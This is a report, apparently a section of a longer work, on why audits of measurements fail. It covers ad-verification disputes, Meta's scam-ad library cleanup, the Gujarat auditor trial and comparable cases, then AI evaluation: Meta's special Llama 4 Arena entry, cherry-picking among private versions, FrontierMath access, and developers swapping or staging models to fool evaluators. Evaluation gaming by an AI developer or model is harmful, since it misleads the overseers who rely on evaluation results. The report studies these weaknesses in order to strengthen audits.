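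*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a 2025 report by Adalytics, used records from three services that send bots around the web for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages or looking for security threats. These bots had visited more than two million websites over seven years. No human took part in any of the visits, so every advertisement in the records had gone to a bot. Adalytics then searched the advertisements' source code for signs of which companies had handled them.

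Adalytics found advertisements from thousands of brands, including US Navy ads whose code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance. Some had gone to bots that declared themselves as bots and had been on the industry's standard list of known bots since 2013. Adalytics also reported that an IAS tool for publishers had labelled declared bots as human 17 percent of the time and undeclared bots as human 77 percent of the time.

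The result embarrassed the industry, but it cost advertisers money only if they were billed for the bot traffic. A company can recognise a bot, let the advertisement appear anyway and remove it from the bill. Adalytics said that logs and invoices from its clients suggested that advertisers had paid for advertisements shown to bots. AdExchanger judged it unclear whether the affected advertisers had been billed.

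DoubleVerify said that Adalytics had ignored this second step. DoubleVerify's staff looked up the examples they could identify in the company's records. The company says it caught every one after the advertisement appeared, then removed it from the billable count or flagged it for a refund. It also said that some customers do not buy the pre-bid service, so a trace of DoubleVerify in the code doesn't prove that the service failed. These points are reasonable, but the most important one, that DoubleVerify caught every example it looked up, relies on the company's own check of its own records.

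In April 2025 the Media Rating Council (MRC) defended the verification companies. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that MRC standards require companies to remove known bots from the count afterwards, but not to block bots beforehand. The MRC advises caution about blocking, because an operator who sees which of its bots get through can learn how to avoid detection. It also complained that Adalytics had never asked it for clarification, and pointed out that nobody had audited Adalytics's methods.

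The memo is also an unusually plain account of what the audits leave out:

| What an advertiser might assume | What the MRC said |
|---|---|
| All the bot-detection products carry accreditation | It had accredited pre-bid detection at DoubleVerify and HUMAN, but not at IAS, and had not audited the IAS and DoubleVerify publisher tools that Adalytics discussed |
| The pre-bid tool stops advertisements from reaching bots | The audit covers the accuracy and availability of the tool's lists, while the buying and selling platforms decide whether to use them |
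| The advertiser does not pay for bots | The MRC sets no rules on billing and has no insight into it |
| The MRC checked the disputed examples | It had not tested each of them, and encouraged the companies to share what they knew |

The third row matters most to an advertiser. The verification company produces a list, a separate platform decides whether to use it, and another company may bill the advertiser. The MRC audits the list and the count, so each company can meet its own standard while the advertiser still pays for an ad shown to a bot.

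A company's description of its product can widen the gap. A buyer told AdExchanger that, based on the wording in one large buying platform's interface, DoubleVerify's tool should have been able to filter out declared bots in real time. AdExchanger found no such wording in two other platforms' interfaces.

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for false advertising and defamation. In April 2026 a federal court in Maryland let most of the claims proceed, for reasons described in Tushnet (2026), *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. The judge noted that DoubleVerify did not allege that most of the challenged statements were literally false. DoubleVerify conceded, for example, that its pre-bid service misses about 1 percent of the simpler kind of bot traffic. The claims depend on what readers would infer, mainly that DoubleVerify's customers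 regularly pay for ads shown to bots. Adalytics had warned readers not to draw conclusions about fault or scale, but the judge found that this warning did not disclaim that specific implication.

The court did not decide whether Adalytics's findings were true. At this stage a judge considers only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if proved, would amount to a legal wrong, and this judge called some of DoubleVerify's allegations less than "overly compelling". DoubleVerify says that at least 62 of the 115 screenshots Adalytics attributed to DoubleVerify customers had no apparent connection to the company. A trial could test that claim and reveal the invoices and logs that would settle the billing dispute.

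Adalytics sells a service that competes with DoubleVerify's and has said that it publishes research partly to attract clients. This commercial interest is a reason to check its work carefully, but it also explains why Adalytics investigated. An outside critic without clients might not have had the invoices, or the money to defend a lawsuit.

The industry is becoming more concentrated. Nielsen agreed in August 2026 to buy DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the sale had not closed by early November. If the sale closes, one company will sell both television ratings and checks on online advertising, and the MRC will have another reason to worry about offending it.

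### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

In 2024, Japanese regulators checked Facebook and Instagram, which were showing users many advertisements for fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements. Officials searched for likely keywords in the Ad Library, a public database of advertisements kept by Meta, which owns both platforms. This was an informal test rather than an audit, but it also involved an outsider sampling records that the company controlled.

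Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 percent. On 31 December 2025, Reuters described Meta's response, based on internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* includes the article among the reporters' prize-winning work.

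Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. After a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and they found none on the last four days of the effort. A prominent member of the ruling party said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule.

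Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said it was disingenuous to call this misleading. He said the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so users no longer saw them. He added that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platform, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

Stone is right that deleting a scam helps the people who would have seen it. His second point fails once Meta targets its deletions at advertisements that match the regulators' search terms. Suppose that 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual searches find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the searches find none, but 97 percent of the scams remain. The searches were a fair guide to the other scams only as long as Meta treated the advertisements they found the same as those they missed.

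The documents leave little doubt that staff understood this. Staff wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta then used the method in other countries. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a full reprint of the Reuters article, quotes a document about a "vast keyword list by country" built to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also had its systems recheck advertisements for violations whenever they appeared in a new library search, so a regulator's own search could cause violating advertisements to be removed from the results.

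Taiwan, by contrast, made verification compulsory, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam. Its digital ministry says that investment scams fell by 96 percent after Taiwan tightened the rules. But Meta's staff found that the company's systems had rerouted many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries. Even an accurate measurement of scams in Taiwan would have missed the harm to users elsewhere.

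### Who found each problem

| Case | Route of influence | What an auditor had examined | Who exposed it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday and Hoy | Inputs, then behaviour under test | The circulation figures themselves, with distributors' records and interviews | Four advertisers | Papers admitted it |
| Indian ratings panel | Inputs | The police relied on a forensic report, which the Enforcement Directorate called superficial | BARC's own contractor | Police case withdrawn; some manipulation acknowledged |
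| Google video advertisements | Scope | YouTube, and limited measurement on partner sites | Adalytics | Google rejects the findings |
| Bots and verification companies | Scope | Detection lists and final counts, but not buying decisions or bills | Adalytics | Companies reject the findings; most of DoubleVerify's lawsuit is going ahead |
| Meta's Ad Library | Behaviour under test | No accredited audit | Reuters, from internal documents | Meta denies misleading anyone |

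No accredited auditor raised the alarm in any of the five cases. Auditors had examined and passed the disputed number in only one, Newsday and Hoy. In the two Adalytics cases, the main questions were outside the audit's scope, and in Japan there was no audit. A more diligent auditor with the same instructions might have caught the problem at Newsday, but would have had no reason to look at an advertiser's invoices or Meta's list of search terms.

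The people who found the problems had either a financial stake or inside access, but none had a duty to look. The restaurants thought they were paying for readers who did not exist, Hansa dealt with the households, Adalytics wanted clients, and Reuters had Meta's documents. Such people would be much less likely to investigate a measurement if its customers lost nothing when it was wrong, or could not tell that they had lost anything.

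Such cases don't show how often audits fail. The American Journalism Review's columnist wrote during the Newsday scandal that circulation fraud had been rare in his more than 30 years of analysing newspapers. His firm belonged to ABC, but the bigger problem is that he could count only the frauds that came to light. The Newsday case doesn't indicate what share of successful frauds eventually become public. If half do, one exposed case suggests about two in total, but if only one in a hundred does, it suggests about a hundred.

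This collection of cases also underrepresents successful audits. When an MRC audit finds a false count and the company corrects it, the finding normally stays in a confidential report. The MRC's public decisions on Nielsen show that it does find serious faults, and the prospect of an audit presumably deters some companies from cheating. Frauds that were never detected are missing from the collection too. Because of these gaps, and because there is no count of all the audits carried out, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than it appears from these cases.

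Estimating how often audits missed false figures would require re-auditing a random sample of companies that had passed, much more thoroughly than the first time. The Audit Bureau of Circulations (ABC) was thorough enough when it re-audited Newsday, which included telephoning subscribers. But ABC chose Newsday because advertisers had sued the paper, so the result is weak evidence about newspapers that nobody sued.

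## Does changing who picks and pays the auditor make audits more truthful?

In 2009, economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began a randomised trial of environmental audits. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of the factories, and sent a second team to some factories to measure the pollution again soon after the auditors left. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported illegal pollution as legal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80 percent (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

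### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. Every factory with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

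The system had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody followed them up.

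### Four changes in one package

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts.

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
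2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. The factory paid nothing and could not hold back the fee.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but got no warning of one.
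4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old arrangement. This showed what auditors wrote when they did not know that anyone would check. The results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the regulator's view of them. The sample was not fully random, because the researchers chose many of the factories whose auditors also worked under the new arrangement.

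### Reported and measured pollution

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 73 percent of factories were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and that only 7 percent were above it. In the repeat measurements, 19 percent were in that range and 59 percent were above the limit.

The repeat readings did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if factories had been saving money by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires. The second team also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. This fits with auditors inventing readings, since sampling a chimney costs money and a figure just under the limit attracts little attention.

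Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings across all the pollutants were within the limit, whereas 56 percent of the repeat measurements were. The table shows this gap for both arrangements. The last column is the gap under the old arrangement minus the trial's estimated effect.

| Pollutants | Excess of reported over measured compliance, old arrangement | Same excess, new arrangement |
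|---|---|---|
| All | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Water | 27 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Air | 31 percentage points | None overall |

The package removed most of the false passes, but about two fifths of those for water remained. Even the air reports were not fully honest, since auditors under the new arrangement still put 39 percent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 percent when the dust was measured again.

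Duflo and colleagues also measured the size of the auditors' errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings of each pollutant vary. Under the old arrangement, auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. For organic waste in water that a factory discharged without further treatment, an error of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit. The new arrangement removed nearly 70 percent of the understatement.

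Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new terms. The trial therefore worked at least partly because the new incentives changed how the same firms reported, not just because it attracted more honest firms.

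About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old arrangement, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

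The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many remained over the limit. Those factories had the most reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

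The researchers estimate that the new arrangement cost $1,300 per factory and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and they note that over a longer period the college staff might begin to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### Which part made the difference?

The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every factory in the treatment group got the same package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The trial therefore can't prove that central payment alone makes auditors honest.

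The timing offers some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect. During 2009, reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new arrangement, probably because they were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began in 2010, reported pollution at these factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other factories. But the researchers did not randomise this change, and before it took effect they had also shown each auditor how accurate its first-year readings were, which might have had some effect even without the pay. Accuracy pay also cannot explain the whole result, because the first three parts of the arrangement were already making a difference in 2009.

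The evidence that the repeat visits themselves improved accuracy is weaker. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked reported more accurately at factories under the old arrangement, perhaps because they suspected that their work there might be checked too. Extra income alone is an unlikely explanation, since a firm with clients in both groups had the same income whichever factory it was visiting.

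The researchers also had reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. An auditor who earns more but whose work isn't checked can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Checks do little if factories can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency then brings in work. Random assignment also fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

### Cars, bonds and company accounts

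New York State has tried a fixed price without random assignment. Private garages test cars for excess emissions at a price set by the state, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Motorists choose the garage, and a garage earns far more from servicing and repairing a car over the years than from testing it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test stations between 2007 and 2010. It found that motorists whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

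The researchers found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this is about one fewer failure in every 80. New stations, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones.

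The number of rivals each station faced was not random, so areas with many stations might differ in ways the data missed. Two comparisons make it less likely that such differences explain the result. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. The effect also appeared in cars built before 2001, whose test is easier to manipulate, and almost vanished in newer ones. However, the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without retesting any cars, whereas the Gujarat team had a second measurement.

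New York also checked its stations. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, and revoked 66 licences. The link between competition and leniency persisted despite these checks, which suggests that a fixed price and an annual check are not enough to prevent leniency when customers can take their business elsewhere. A larger market of AI auditors may likewise not produce better audits, because a developer with ten auditors to choose from can look for the most lenient.

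Bond ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In 1970, the rating agency Moody's stopped charging investors for its judgments of how likely borrowers were to repay, and began charging the bond issuers, the companies borrowing the money. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same switch in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before its switch, but not afterwards.

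S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This reduced the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer around $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. In the journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) reported that the ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greater. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so a general change in the bond market would not explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's.

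A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too harsh before, or issuers may have shared more private information once they were paying. So this evidence shows that the payer influenced the rating, but the Gujarat trial is much better evidence that auditors reported something false.

In the United States, companies still hire and pay their own auditors, but since the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has supervised those auditors. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. Some foreign governments refuse to let its inspectors in, even though companies from those countries sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not.

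Lamoreaux found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive or had serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their audits were better whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. Countries that refuse foreign inspectors may differ in other ways that affect audits, but the study suggests that supervising auditors can improve their work without changing who pays them. Supervision would also be easier to introduce in AI than a new payment system.

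### Other ways to pay for AI audits

AI evaluators depend on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors who compete for these companies' contracts may approve whatever they see. They list four other sources of money, which a funder could combine.

- *Insurers* could pay for audits of the developers they cover. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want the truth. But this applies only to harms in the policy, and some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks.
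- *A regulator* could run a common fund. This is the closest to the Gujarat arrangement, and the regulator could assign the auditors as well as pay them.
- *Businesses that use AI* in high-stakes or regulated work could pay. A hospital wants to know whether a model is reliable, much as an advertiser wants an honest audience count. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power grid.
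- *An industry-wide levy* could support audits through an industry body or an independent organisation. Even a small levy could pay for many more audits than take place now. If the developers controlled the body, however, they would still be choosing their auditors, only collectively.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they found little evidence on how well any of these models works and recommend research rather than a particular model. They also propose safeguards that would work with any source of funding. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several contributors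 work for evaluation organisations that would probably gain from more spending on audits, though those organisations would also face stricter supervision.

Who pays for an audit may matter less than who controls how the money is spent. By 2013, the Media Rating Council was already hiring accounting firms to audit ratings companies, which paid for the audits. Duflo and colleagues nonetheless wrote that year that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. AI developers could likewise pay for their audits, provided that someone else chose the auditor and set the terms.

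### What would carry over to AI

The Gujarat reforms made auditors more willing to measure pollution and report what they found by changing whether it paid to lie or skip the work. Auditors could reach the same chimneys and drains under both arrangements.

Even an honest auditor in the trial could record a misleadingly low reading, because auditors and factories agreed on visit dates in advance under both arrangements. A factory could run its filters or turn down its boiler for the day. The researchers expected this to happen more, if anything, where auditors had become honest, because a factory that can no longer buy a good report has more reason to stage a low reading. An AI developer facing a newly independent evaluator would have the same incentive to stage good results.

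Even when evaluators are paid independently, developers can still pressure them by controlling access to models. The factories in the Gujarat trial had fixed sites and were under court order to submit audits, whereas AI developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator may avoid awkward findings for fear of losing access to future models. A central fund could guarantee the evaluator's salary, but the developer could still refuse to let it test the next model. Random assignment therefore requires a law that makes developers admit whichever evaluator they are assigned. Even in Gujarat, where factories could be closed for not submitting an audit, around 30 percent of those in the trial submitted none in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

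AI also has fewer evaluators to choose from. The Gujarat trial began with 42 audit firms that could all take the same standard measurements. AI evaluation relies on a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff between them. One may concentrate on deceptive behaviour and another on biological risks, so a random draw could easily send the wrong experts. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would suit AI too, but they bring back some of the closeness between auditor and client that random assignment is meant to prevent.

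The repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. At a factory, a second team could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Repeating an AI evaluation requires the same model under the same conditions, most of which the developer controls. The developer may also have updated the model in the meantime, and proving that both teams tested the same model is a separate technical problem.

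The scores will also vary by chance. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a certain kind of programming task, and two honest evaluators each give it 100 fresh tasks of that kind. About one time in twenty, their scores will differ by 14 points or more. With 1,000 tasks each, the equivalent gap is about 4 points, but writing and running that many realistic tasks can be expensive.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is risky in AI because two honest evaluators can get different results. In Gujarat, both teams followed the same procedure, so the second reading was a good standard for judging the first. A second AI evaluator may get a higher score just by writing better prompts or giving the model more attempts. If evaluators lost money whenever they disagreed with a colleague, they would have a reason to stick to familiar methods and might stop looking for abilities that others had missed.

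An inspector could check the evaluator's work without repeating the test, by comparing the saved questions and answers with the published report. This would catch an evaluator that had skipped tests or softened its conclusions, much as the repeat visits in Gujarat caught auditors who had invented readings. But it would not catch a developer that had substituted a different model for the test. In emissions testing, dishonest garages sometimes connect the equipment to a clean car of the same make and model as the customer's. This trick passed 1,400 faulty vehicles in Atlanta over five months. The mechanic has to take part in that fraud, whereas an AI developer could switch models on its own servers without the evaluator knowing.

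## How can a developer influence an AI evaluation, and has it happened?

Most of the documented cases involve benchmarks, which are fixed tests used to compare models. Developers run many of these tests themselves and advertise the scores, so benchmarks are easier for outsiders to study than confidential audits. The same methods of influencing results would work on both.

### Entering a special version

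In April 2025 LMArena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, publicly criticised Meta over one of its entries. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

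When Meta released the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, its announcement advertised the model with an LMArena score of 1417 that belonged to "an experimental chat version". Meta had entered that version on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the announcement and quotes LMArena's statement.

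LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which The Decoder (2025) took as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the ranking. Neowin reported that the unmodified version later ranked below rival models that were months old.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry correctly. It added that Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the free model. A Meta executive denied manipulation. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according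 to The Decoder.

Meta advertised one model with another's score, but it is less clear whether it meant to mislead. Both the label and the announcement used the word "experimental", which is evidence against a plan to deceive. LeCun's remark suggests that Meta did intend to mislead, although he made it while leaving to found his own company. Outsiders had the ordinary model's weights, so they could establish that the score wasn't its own. This would be harder with a model that stays on the developer's servers.

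### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta had also tested many other versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and looked for models under false names. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release, plus 16 on a separate image ranking. They found ten from Google. LMArena published scores only for models that developers released, so a company could test many versions and drop the weaker ones without their scores becoming public.

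Publishing only the highest score raises the published result even if all the versions are equally good. An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and its *standard error* is roughly how far it typically differs from the model's true level. Suppose that 27 versions all have a true level of 1,300 and a standard error of 10. Some will score too high by chance and others too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high on average, so the company can expect to publish about 1,320 for a model whose true level is 1,300.

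| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 10 | In points, if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

A 20-point lead means winning about 53 contests in 100 instead of 50, which is a small difference in quality. But it can change a model's rank, because many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in their internal selection, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

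LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct, and those margins suggest a standard error of about 10 points. But the objection doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but they reported about 100 points for ten versions in their summary and about 50 points for twenty in their main text. LMArena pointed out that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. That fits the table if the standard error is 5. The gain can be larger when the versions really differ, but part of it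 is then genuine, because the company has found the version that voters like best.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new votes arrive. It does, but it fades slowly if the votes from private testing stay in the calculation. Suppose 2,000 such votes put a model 20 points too high. The excess would fall to about 10 points after 2,000 new votes and about five after 6,000. If the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Counting only new votes would remove the bias at once.

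The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes in the ranking, and they began the study because they thought their model was getting too few contests. They found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was available. LMArena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024, that anyone could test as many versions as LMArena's capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025.

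LMArena first defended itself by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because the unpublished scores let companies cherry-pick. Singh and colleagues want every score to stay public and each company to be limited to perhaps three private versions at a time. Nobody has shown that Meta ran its 27 versions to benefit from lucky votes, and developers have ordinary engineering reasons to compare versions.

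MLCommons, an industry association that produces benchmarks, plans a service that separates practice tests from official ones. If the official test uses fresh questions, a model version that scored well on the practice tests by luck will lose its advantage. Google and Microsoft, which both develop models, are among the backers.

### What disclosure can expose

An auditor who studied only the released Llama 4 could not have discovered the 27 other versions, even with access to its full weights. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using much simpler models, such as ones that predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Many such models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, so a company that wants a specific answer can look for an accurate model that gives it.

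In *soft manipulation*, the company trains many models by ordinary methods and keeps the one that gives the convenient answer, while in *hard manipulation* it edits the numbers inside a finished model. A model counts as equally good if its error on data kept out of training, L, satisfies L ≤ (1 + ε)L\*, where L\* is the best-performing model's error and ε is a small tolerance, such as 1 percent.

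Hard manipulation works because a flexible model has at least as many adjustable parameters as the accuracy check has cases. Edits to those parameters can then change the model's answer for one person while cancelling out for everyone else. On four standard datasets, with a tolerance of 1 percent, Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for all but one of the people they checked.

Soft manipulation could affect fewer people. At the same tolerance, the share of people whose decision it could reverse was 4.6 percent in a census dataset and 48.5 percent in a small German credit dataset. Requiring the models to pass further accuracy and fairness checks reduced these shares to 3.4 and 35 percent.

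The table gives Chou and colleagues' assessment of what an auditor could detect if the company described its work vaguely but avoided outright lies.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The same, and permission to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| The same, and the training data and code | Found | Missed |
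| The same, and a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Found | Found |

An auditor with the training data and code can detect a hard edit, because rerunning the code produces the unedited model. Rerunning it doesn't reveal soft manipulation, because the company did train the model with that code, so the result matches what it submitted. To detect soft manipulation, the auditor needs to know what the company discarded. Registering a plan in advance helps, though a company could search privately and then register the plan.

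The experiments did not involve language models, and retraining a large one would cost far too much for an ordinary audit, so the third row of the table is optimistic for AI developers. The point about discarded versions applies better to language models because it does not depend on the type of model. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with some court rulings, and found no field that required companies to register such a plan.

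### Seeing the questions in advance

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them. The following month, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI also has access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 held back for independent checks, which Epoch was still preparing in January 2025.

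In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, who acknowledged that OpenAI had tested o3 in-house and that Epoch had not yet verified the result. According to BusinessGhana, many of the academics who contributed to the benchmark, FrontierMath, had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that drew attention to OpenAI's involvement, urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing.

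OpenAI's staff said that they had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. No public evidence contradicts them, but an outsider could hardly check. A developer can benefit from the questions without training on them, for example by using them to decide which of several versions to release, and an auditor would not detect this by searching the training data.

After its release, o3 scored lower on FrontierMath than OpenAI had implied. This is weak evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both tests. A difference in the version tested or the computing power allowed seems at least as likely to explain the lower score. By September 2026, a rival's model could also do well on the hardest problems. OpenAI's own launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave that model 97.6 percent on them and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 83 percent,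 according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Anthropic did not commission FrontierMath, so a developer does not seem to need OpenAI's privileges to score well now, though this doesn't settle what happened with o3.

Chatbot Arena also supplies developers with questions, because a company that runs its own model receives everything visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's questions. To test how much this might help, they trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on similar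 questions can improve results on a test, but not how much it would raise a score in the Arena itself.

### Contamination

Test questions can also get into the training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks taken from real bugs in public software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. Because the software is public, many of the solutions are too.

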